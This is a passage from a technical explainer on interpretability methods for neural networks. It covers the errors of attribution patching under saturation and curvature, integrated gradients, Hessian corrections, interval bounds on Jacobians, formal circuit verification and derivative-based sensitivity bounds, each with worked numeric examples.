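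The missing residual causes even larger errors across several layers. Li intervened at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the effects on layer 5 features. When the change was converted into layer 4 features on the way, the median error was 0.884 with the standard graph, 0.999 with the margin graph and 0.996 with exact layer 4 activations. Taking the derivative straight through both blocks, and selecting features only at the end, reduced it to 0.053. Multiplying sparse connections layer by layer can therefore lose nearly all of an effect that the network's own derivatives predict well.

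## Check for saturation and curvature

The function $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. At the input $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, so $y$ is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either input alone to zero lowers the sum to 1, which leaves $y$ unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers $y$ to 0. A researcher who checked only the derivatives and the effect of ablating each input separately would wrongly conclude that $y$ depends on neither.

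*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small ReLU network that computes this function. In saturation, an output stops responding to inputs on which it still depends. Unlike an input behind a closed switch, which has no effect at the moment, these inputs are producing the output, but their derivatives are zero because together they exceed the amount required to produce it.

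The pair test from the previous section detects the problem here, since $I = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. But if three inputs of 1 fed the same function, removing any two would leave $y$ at 1, and only removing all three would change it. Testing every combination of 32 active features would take $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) runs.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers who study language models usually test a component by activation patching, which needs two prompts. In one pair from *AtP*, one prompt asks for Barcelona's country and the other asks for Beijing's. Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then rerun the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The component's effect is the change in a score, such as the log probability of "Spain".

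Attribution patching replaces the last run with the linear estimate from the first section, $\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$. Here $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient of the score on the Barcelona prompt, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component, while activation patching needs a separate run for each one.

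Researchers usually compromise by ranking all components with attribution patching and then patching only those at the top of the list. This catches components whose estimates are too large but misses any whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because nobody tests them. The missed components are the errors that matter for a claim of sparsity, since the claim is about the connections the researcher left out.

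The test also works in the other direction. The researcher can start from the contrasting prompt and restore the original activations one at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain when the direction matters. They call a function like the opening example an OR gate, because either input is enough, and they contrast it with an AND gate, which needs all its inputs. The function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ behaves as an AND gate when its inputs are 0 or 1:

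| Measurement | OR: $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ | AND: $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at $(1,1)$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Change in $y$ on removing one input from $(1,1)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Derivatives at $(0,0)$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Change in $y$ on restoring one input to $(0,0)$ | +1 | 0 |

Neither starting point reveals both gates, so a sparse Jacobian at one end of a comparison can miss connections that are obvious at the other. Taking the derivatives at both ends takes only twice as much computation.

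A search that removes connections one by one, keeping each removal that does no harm, does slightly better on the OR gate. It drops $x_1$ without any loss but then cannot drop $x_2$, so it reports only one of the two connections, and the search order determines which. Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions. Connections that they find only by removing inputs belong to AND gates, those that they find only by restoring inputs belong to OR gates, and those that they find both ways are additive. In language models, they found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function. They assume that the gate feeds the output directly, and some additive connections are misclassified if one search is stricter than the other.

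### An early comparison of the two

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with the real effects in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. The agreement was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimated effects were about twice the size of the real ones. For one of the worst cases, they gradually moved the activation from its original value to its corrupted one. The score followed a concave curve, so its slope at the start overestimated the total change.

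Even so, ranking connections by attribution patching recovered known circuits better than a search based on activation patching did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong. But researchers usually count a sparse Jacobian's entries by applying a threshold to their sizes, and that count can be wrong when the sizes are.

Syed and colleagues also point out that every estimate is zero when the score is the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero when nothing is patched, so the unpatched run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero for every component, including the most important ones. Scores such as the difference between the logits (the model's raw scores) of two answers avoid this.

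### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

*AtP* identifies two common ways in which attribution patching misses an important component. One is saturation in the attention layers. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight $w$ depends on its score $s$ through an S-shaped curve,

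$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-c)}},$$

where $c$ depends on the other tokens' scores. Take $c = 0$ and a score of 8. The weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only 0.00034. If patching lowers the score to −2, the linear estimate is that the weight falls by 0.003. It really falls by 0.88, more than 250 times as much.

The correction computes this step exactly. The researcher combines the patched query or key with the unpatched others, recomputes the softmax, and multiplies the true change in each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. In the example, this multiplies the gradient by −0.88 instead of −0.003. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. This correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components on the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B. Everything after the softmax is still a linear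 estimate.

The other failure comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

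AtP* reduces this risk with a procedure called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, GradDrop sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and estimates every component's effect again. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.1. The score is $(10 + 0 + 1)/11 = 1$, so the component no longer looks negligible, although the exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

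Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes these errors. For three neurons that GradDrop rescued, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The two large ratios are consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its error must have another explanation, perhaps two indirect paths that cancel each other. GradDrop also helped less when estimates were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on the next.

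The method that combines both corrections, AtP\*, still estimates the effect of patching one component at a time. In the opening example that effect is zero, so even a perfect estimate would miss both inputs. The method comes with a check that can detect them. It patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that contain a given component with that of the sets that don't. If each input enters a set with probability $p$, a set containing $x_1$ also contains $x_2$ with probability $p$, and $y$ falls only when both are patched. The estimate for each input is therefore $-p$, or −0.5 when $p$ is one half. *AtP* treats this kind of interaction as a source of bias, which is right for measuring single effects, but the bias is useful for detecting hidden dependence.

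### Averaging the derivative along a path

A derivative at one point misses whatever happened on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

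This method is called integrated gradients, and Fillingham and colleagues used it to rank connections in their benchmark. In the opening example, let the baseline be $(0,0)$. The line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum of the inputs is $2\alpha$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so they average 0.5, and each input receives an attribution of 0.5. The attributions add up to 1, which is the change in $y$ between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for networks made of the usual activation functions, including ReLU.

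In practice, the researcher replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300. If the function rises only within 1% of the path, ten evenly spaced points will probably miss the rise. The researcher can detect this by checking completeness, because the attributions will not add up to the change in the output. Most of the path may also lie in the flat region, where a trained network's gradients are small but seldom exactly zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much such gradients affect the result.

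All the inputs have to move together. If only $x_1$ moves, from 1 to 0, while $x_2$ stays at 1, the sum never drops below 1, so the derivative stays at zero and integrated gradients assigns $x_1$ zero attribution. Zhang and Wang use this one-at-a-time version as a benchmark for the accuracy of attribution patching, because with enough points it reproduces the effect of activation patching exactly. It therefore also misses the saturated effects that activation patching misses. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt at ten points per head, whereas moving everything together takes ten. But an attribution from the joint path mixes a component's own effect with its interactions, so the 0.5 for $x_1$ does not predict the effect of any single ablation.

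Even the joint path can miss a connection. Take $y = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is the smaller input, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero and $x_1$ receives the whole attribution. But ablating $x_2$ by setting it to zero changes $y$ from 1 to 0, which reveals the connection.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a method that switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all possible orders. That method gives each input half the credit, and they consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. That may be true of dividing up credit, but whether $y$ depends on $x_2$ has only one answer, and integrated gradients give the wrong one here. Shrikumar and colleagues get the even split with a single backward pass by handling the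 positive and negative contributions to each neuron separately.

Shrikumar and colleagues also found the problem in a network trained to detect DNA sequences that contained both of two particular patterns. Integrated gradients occasionally failed to credit one of the patterns even when it was clearly present. But on images of handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as the plain gradient times the input. They infer that saturation is uncommon there, so how much it matters depends on what the network has learned to do.

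The choice of baseline can also hide a connection. If the baseline in the opening example is $(1, 0)$, then $y$ is 1 along the whole path, so both attributions are zero. A contrasting prompt can easily have this effect by removing only one of two backup signals. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report the reference and the path with the result. For a claim of sparsity, it makes sense to try several baselines and keep any connection that appears with at least one of them.

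### Adding a correction for curvature

If the score bends smoothly, one can measure the bend at the starting point instead of following the whole path. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives with respect to the component's activation. The second-order estimate adds half of $\delta^\top H \delta$ to the linear one:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

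A Hessian-vector product (HVP) can be computed without forming the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_a M$. Its dot product with $\delta$ is a single number, and a backward pass through that calculation gives the vector $H\delta$. The required term is the dot product of $\delta$ and $H\delta$.

Suppose the score is $M(a) = a^3$ and patching moves $a$ from 2 to 1. The true change is −7. The slope at 2 is 12, so the linear estimate is −12. The second derivative at 2 is also 12, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \times 12 = 6$, and the corrected estimate is −6. The correction reduces the error from 5 to 1.

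Splitting the change into smaller steps reduces the error further. With two steps, the researcher estimates the change from 2 to 1.5 using the derivatives at 2, which gives −4.5, and the change from 1.5 to 1 using the derivatives at 1.5, which gives −2.25. The total is −6.75, with an error of 0.25. Zhang and Wang prove that with $K$ steps the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, provided the second derivatives do not change too abruptly along the way.

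They tested the correction on attention heads in several models. In one task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and in another it must recall facts. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
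|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too costly to run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |

The second-order correction removes most of the linear estimate's error on GPT-2 and Llama, but on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles it. Activations in Pythia-410M change so much that a parabola fitted at the starting point is far off by the end. Zhang and Wang report that three or more steps fix this, though even with five the error is only slightly below that of the linear estimate. A researcher who adds a second-order term should also try several steps and check whether the estimate stops changing.

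The last two rows are harder to explain. One-at-a-time integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M their error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Either the score changes very sharply somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature causes part of the gap. In both cases, the corrected estimates are still too inaccurate to replace direct patching of the most important heads.

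### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides it by the linear estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the cubic example the score is $12/(2 \times 12) = 0.5$, and the linear estimate's actual error is $5/12$ of the estimate, or about 0.42. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable.

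On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40%. These included 89% of the estimates whose relative error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had such errors, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore useful for ruling out large errors, even though most flagged estimates don't have them, because a researcher can patch the flagged components directly.

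The check can catch underestimates, as it does for a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words. Patching this head changes the score by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the cutoff, and one correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

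A few exact measurements can correct part of the error in attribution patching. Zhang and colleagues noticed that on a single prompt the errors mostly have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the others. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur for the same component across prompts, and corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. Errors with a consistent sign do not average out, so a connection may look weak on average over thousands of prompts because of the method's error.

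### A nearly linear layer inside a curved network

In one-feature tests, Farnik and colleagues found that most output features respond to an input feature along a straight line. Those tests cover one MLP layer, and a feature's effect can become curved as it passes through later layers. Suppose a layer computes $u = 3a$ and a later one computes $u^2$. The first function has no curvature, but the second derivative of the result with respect to $a$ is 18.

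Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the full path from a component to the model's output with the curvature of the component's activation function. Across three models, the full path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the linear estimate with the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from the part of the network after the component.

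Some of their other results complicate this. For neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error of the linear estimate was 35.2% when they patched the neuron's total before the activation function, but 4.3% when they patched its output. The two paths differ only by the neuron's own GELU, so that function seems to account for much of the error for neurons. The results for attention heads support the conclusion more clearly. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, after the softmax, so all of the 18% error on GPT-2 must arise in later parts of the network.

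Changes to single SAE features are often small enough that saturation and curvature matter little. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, linear estimates of the effect on the model's answer had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects, and adding the second-order term removed 81% to 86% of the small remaining error. These tests measured effects on the final answer, so they did not involve a later SAE whose TopK selection could change.

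### Why second derivatives miss the opening example

A ReLU function has no curvature except at its corners, so at $(1,1)$ the function $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ has a gradient of zero and a Hessian of zero. Even for the joint change from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the corrected estimate is $0 + 0$, while the true change is −1. Zhang and Wang's theory excludes this case because it assumes that the score has continuous second derivatives. Their procedure treats the reliability score as infinite when the linear estimate is exactly zero, so it would flag the inputs, but the correction it then adds would be zero.

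Rounding off the corner helps less than one might hope. Replace the ReLU in the network with softplus, a smooth version of it, by setting

$$y = 1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{10(1 - x_1 - x_2)}\big).$$

This differs from the original function by less than 0.07 everywhere. For the joint change from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the linear estimate is −0.00009 and the corrected one is −0.001, still a thousandth of the true change. The reliability score of 10 correctly indicates that the linear estimate is unreliable, even though the correction fails. The bend is too far from $(1,1)$ for its effect there to show how large the bend is.

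Methods that take derivatives at other points along the path do find it. The multi-step correction with five steps on the original function evaluates the gradient where both inputs are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The gradient is zero at the first three points and $(1,1)$ at the other two, which contribute −0.4 each, for a total of −0.8. The second-order terms add nothing. Integrated gradients also work for functions with sharp corners. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that the attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for their softplus approximations.

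Before doing any of these calculations, a researcher can test whether a sparse description has missed something because of saturation by removing everything it leaves out in a single run and checking whether the output changes. In the opening example, the Jacobian at $(1,1)$ leaves out both inputs, and removing them together takes $y$ from 1 to 0. Splitting the removed set in half won't show which inputs matter here, because removing either half alone changes nothing. Integrated gradients along the joint path, or restoring each input separately from $(0,0)$, will identify both.

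## Bound a connection over a whole range of inputs

Because a neuron can always turn on between two tested points, a guarantee over a whole range of inputs has to come from the layer's weights. A saturating function of one input shows how to calculate one:

$$y = 3\max(0,\,x+1) - 3\max(0,\,x-1).$$

Below $x = -1$ both neurons are off and $y$ is 0. Between −1 and 1 only the first is on, and $y$ rises with slope 3. Above 1 both are on, their slopes cancel, and $y$ stays at 6.

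### Intervals for the slopes

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) give the rules for adding and multiplying these ranges in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. To find their product, multiply each end of one range by each end of the other; the product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four results.

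Suppose $x$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. The first neuron's total is then between 2.5 and 3.5, and the second's is between 0.5 and 1.5. Both neurons are on throughout this range, so the derivative is exactly $3 - 3 = 0$ and $y$ does not depend on $x$ there.

If we widen the range to run from 0 to 2.5, the first total is between 1 and 3.5, so that neuron is still always on. The second is between −1 and 1.5, so its slope may be 0 or 1. The derivative therefore lies between $3 - 3 = 0$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. Over a range of width 2.5, $y$ can change by at most $3 \times 2.5 = 7.5$. Its actual change is 3, from 3 to 6.

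The same steps work for a whole MLP layer, since only the slopes in $J = A\,D\,B$ depend on the input. Give each input feature its own interval, which together make a box. For the lower limit of a neuron's total, combine each positive weight with the feature's lowest value and each negative weight with its highest, then add the constant. The upper limit reverses the choice. These limits determine the lowest slope $\underline{s}_l$ and the highest slope $\overline{s}_l$ that neuron $l$ can have in the box. With $c_l = A_{il}B_{lj}$ for the path through neuron $l$, the entry $J_{ij}$ lies between

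$$\sum_{c_l>0} c_l\,\underline{s}_l + \sum_{c_l<0} c_l\,\overline{s}_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{c_l>0} c_l\,\overline{s}_l + \sum_{c_l<0} c_l\,\underline{s}_l.$$

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses these formulas for networks with one hidden layer and extends them to deeper ones. It assumes that the activation function's slope is never negative. GELU's slope falls to about −0.13, but the two formulas above are still correct for it.

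If $M$ is the larger of the two limits in absolute value, changing feature $j$ by $\delta$ inside the box changes the score of output feature $i$ by at most $M|\delta|$. $M$ is never larger than $C_{ij}$, the bound that holds for all inputs, which is 6 in the example. The bound $M|\delta|$ applies to scores before TopK. To extend it to activations, a researcher also has to show that no feature's margin is small enough for the selection to change, as in Li's test.

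When only one feature varies, a single ReLU layer of 2,048 neurons produces at most 2,049 straight segments. Computing the derivative on each segment gives the exact answer, so intervals are unnecessary. Intervals become useful when other features vary too, or when more layers follow.

### Why the bounds are loose

The bound of 7.5 is too large because the calculation applies a slope of 3 to the entire range, but the slope is 3 only from 0 to 1. Splitting the range at its midpoint lowers the bound to $3 \times 1.25 = 3.75$, because the derivative is 0 from 1.25 to 2.5. Splitting at 1, where the second neuron switches, gives the true value of 3. Gründler and colleagues automate this by repeatedly splitting the boxes that contribute most of the uncertainty, and they prove that the gap between their upper and lower bounds shrinks to zero. Their experiments have only one or two input dimensions,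 and halving the range of each of 32 active features would create $2^{32}$ boxes.

The bounds are also loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, even though they all respond to the same inputs. For example, the function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x)$ is always zero, but for $x$ between −1 and 1 the formulas give bounds of −1 and 1 on its derivative.

The same problem makes the neurons' totals look more variable than they are. Suppose 32 active features each range from 0 to 5 and feed a neuron through weights of size 0.1. The interval for the neuron's total is 16 wide. If the activations were independent and evenly spread, about 95% of the totals would fall in a range only 3.3 wide. The calculation would therefore leave many neurons undecided even though they almost never switch. An exact answer is hard to compute. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh cite a proof that finding the largest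 total derivative is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

The bounds get looser with depth because each layer's overestimates carry into the next. For example, a second layer that computes $v = 3\max(0,\,y-7)$ always outputs 0, since $y$ never exceeds 6. But for $x$ between 0 and 2.5, the derivative bound shows only that $y$ lies between 3 and $3 + 7.5 = 10.5$, so it can't rule out the new neuron switching on. The neuron's slope must then be bounded between 0 and 1, which gives a bound of 0 to 9 on the derivative of $v$ and 22.5 on the change in $v$.

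Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, measured both effects on small ReLU networks. They bounded the largest sum of absolute derivatives in any row of the Jacobian, over a box around one input. One of the methods they compared, *LipBaB* (2021), multiplies interval matrices layer by layer and splits cases to tighten the result. Their own method replaces constant limits with sloping lines, which follow the true range more closely, and then splits undecided neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, the bounds were:

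| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 15.49 | 15.71 | timed out | timed out |
| Shi, Wang and colleagues, with splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| *RecurJac* | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| *LipBaB* | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| Product of the layers' norms, valid for every input | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

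In the smallest box, every method that uses the box found the exact value. At radius 0.2, two of them gave worse results than the crude product of norms, which ignores the box. Results also worsened with depth. On networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the three methods came within 4% of the exact value at depth 2, but at depth 8 they returned 30 (Shi, Wang and colleagues), 195 (*RecurJac*) and 964 (*LipBaB*).

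The bounds are too loose to rule out connections in larger networks. For a six-layer image classifier, Shi, Wang and colleagues obtained an average bound of about 1.05 million. This was about 350 times tighter than the product-of-norms bound, but it still allows derivatives averaging about 340 across the 3,072 input values.

Their most encouraging result for single connections comes from a four-layer network, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, that predicts whether a person has a high income. They varied one input, such as weekly working hours, from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, kept the person's other inputs fixed, and bounded the derivative over that range. For working hours, the lower limit was positive for 98 of 100 people, which proves that more hours always raised the network's high-income score for those people. The same proof succeeded for 40 people with age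 and for 5 with capital gains. The procedure could also rule out a connection if both limits were close to zero.

### Verifying a circuit against its network

A list of retained connections can be accurate even if some of the omitted derivatives are large, because the omitted effects may cancel. It makes sense, then, to bound the error of the whole simplified description directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components that are supposed to account for its behavior. They fix the outputs of all other components at constants $\alpha$, usually zero. A circuit $C$ of a network $G$ is input-robust over a set of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$, with tolerance $\delta$, if

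$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $\overline{C}$ stands for the components outside the circuit, and $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small boxes around a few chosen inputs.

In the opening example, the circuit that keeps the first neuron and fixes the second at zero computes $3\max(0, x+1)$, so it differs from the network by $3\max(0, x-1)$. The difference is 0 up to $x = 1$ and reaches 4.5 at $x = 2.5$. With a tolerance of 1.5, the circuit is input-robust for inputs from 0 to 1.5 but not from 0 to 2.5.

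To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the program α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The shared input lets the program compare the outputs at the same $x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the example network and its circuit both range from 3 to 6, so bounding them separately allows a difference of 3, even though their outputs are identical at every $x$ in this range.

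Hadad and colleagues start from the full network and try to remove each component in turn, keeping a removal only if the circuit still passes a check. One version of the search checks just three inputs. The other requires a proof for the boxes around them. They then verified the circuits from both versions on four small vision models:

| Model's task | Components | Size when checked at three inputs | Size with proof | Share of three-input circuits that pass verification | Time to find a proven circuit |
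|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The circuits checked at only three inputs failed in 53% to 90% of cases. Finding each circuit took less than a third of a second on average. This version of sampling never tried other inputs inside the boxes, so the comparison does not show how well sampling could do. The failure rate also depends on the criterion. In the table's digit experiment, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the three-input circuits passed.

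A sparse description of the digit network can quickly stop being sparse as the boxes around the inputs widen. At the three inputs alone, an average of 12.6 of the 34 neurons were enough. The proven circuits needed an average of 14.5 neurons when each pixel could vary by 0.005, 15.8 when it could vary by 0.01, and 28.8 when it could vary by 0.05. Some of these neurons may have stayed only because the verifier couldn't settle a query within its 45-second limit.

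Fixing the other components at zero is also questionable, since they may never be zero in the real network. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, in which the other components may take any values they reach on inputs from the boxes. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean patching passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits built to pass it were about as large as the ones that failed, but on the everyday images both kinds kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so there was little sparsity to certify.

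The same methods can show that a description cannot be much sparser. Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks the agreement. In the saturated function $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the two inputs together form a blocking set, but neither does alone. If adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. A valid circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set.

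None of these experiments involved a language model or SAE features. The everyday-image network required 72 queries at about 41 seconds each. At that rate, running one query for each of the 1,024 possible connections between active SAE features on a token would take almost 12 hours. A single MLP layer might take less time per query because it is shallower, or more because it is wider.

### What "Certified Circuits" certifies

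Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, did reach a language model, GPT-2 small, but their guarantee concerns the examples used to find a circuit. Their method deletes each example with some probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. The method certifies a component as excluded if the algorithm leaves it out equally consistently, and otherwise abstains. With 99.9% confidence, these certified decisions would stay the same after any

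$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. The default settings for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, give $r = 1$. Anani and colleagues report values of $r$ up to 59. With the same $\tau$, the formula gives 59 when $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.99, which leaves each run with about 1% of the examples.

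On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the full model's accuracy on three tasks with 12.9%, 12.5% and 1.0% of the model's connections. Without certification, the same algorithm needed 30%, 20% and 4%. But the final circuit leaves out every component on which the method abstains, so part of the reduction comes from dropping undecided components. A smaller circuit that still does the task is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the dropped components have no effect.

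A stable answer can also be wrong. If the circuit-finding algorithm relies on derivatives and every example saturates the same output, the algorithm will leave out the same important input in all 1,000 runs, and the method will certify the exclusion. Anani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on larger language models. Running time is less of an obstacle than it is for formal verification, because reusing stored calculations keeps it to about 2.4 times that of the original algorithm.

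### Bounding the average effect

Bounds for the worst input may be too strict for someone who wants to know whether a connection usually matters. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, connected derivatives to a different quantity, the variance of the output that an input causes alone or together with other inputs. To calculate it for $x_i$, hold the other inputs fixed, find the variance of the output as $x_i$ varies, and average the result over the other inputs. If all inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this variance $T_i$ satisfies

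$$T_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits the proof to Sobol’ and Kucherenko. The proof uses an inequality for functions of one variable. If $u$ averages zero between 0 and 1, the average of $u^2$ is at most $1/\pi^2$ times the average of its squared derivative. The two sides are equal for $u(x) = \cos(\pi x)$. The bound on $T_i$ follows from fixing the other inputs, subtracting the output's average over $x_i$, applying the inequality, and averaging over the other inputs.

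For the AND gate $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, both derivatives are zero at $(0,0)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 when the inputs add up to more than 1, which happens half the time, so the mean squared derivative is 0.5 and the bound is $0.5/\pi^2 \approx 0.051$. With $x_2$ fixed at $t$, the output has variance $t^3/3 - t^4/4$ as $x_1$ varies, and averaging over $t$ gives the true value, $1/12 - 1/20 = 1/30 \approx 0.033$. The output's total variance is $1/18$, so $x_1$ is involved in 60% of it, compared with an upper limit of 91% from the bound.

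$T_i$ is also the mean squared error of the best approximation that ignores $x_i$. If the inputs are independent, the best approximation that ignores several of them has a mean squared error of at most the sum of their $T_i$ values, so average errors are much easier to control than worst-case errors. As an earlier section showed, leaving out 1,000 connections with derivatives of at most 0.01 each can cause an error of 10. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.01^2/\pi^2 \approx 0.01$, so the typical error is at most about 0.1.

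The bound also depends on the input's range and distribution. According to *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014), the bound for a uniform input between $a$ and $b$ is $(b-a)^2$ times as large as for one between 0 and 1. A feature that ranges from 0 to 5 therefore has a bound 25 times as large for the same derivatives. Other distributions need different constants, called Poincaré constants, in place of $1/\pi^2$. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016), Roustant, Barthe and Iooss give the constant for a standard normal input as 1. The bound is exact for the sum of two independent standard normal inputs.

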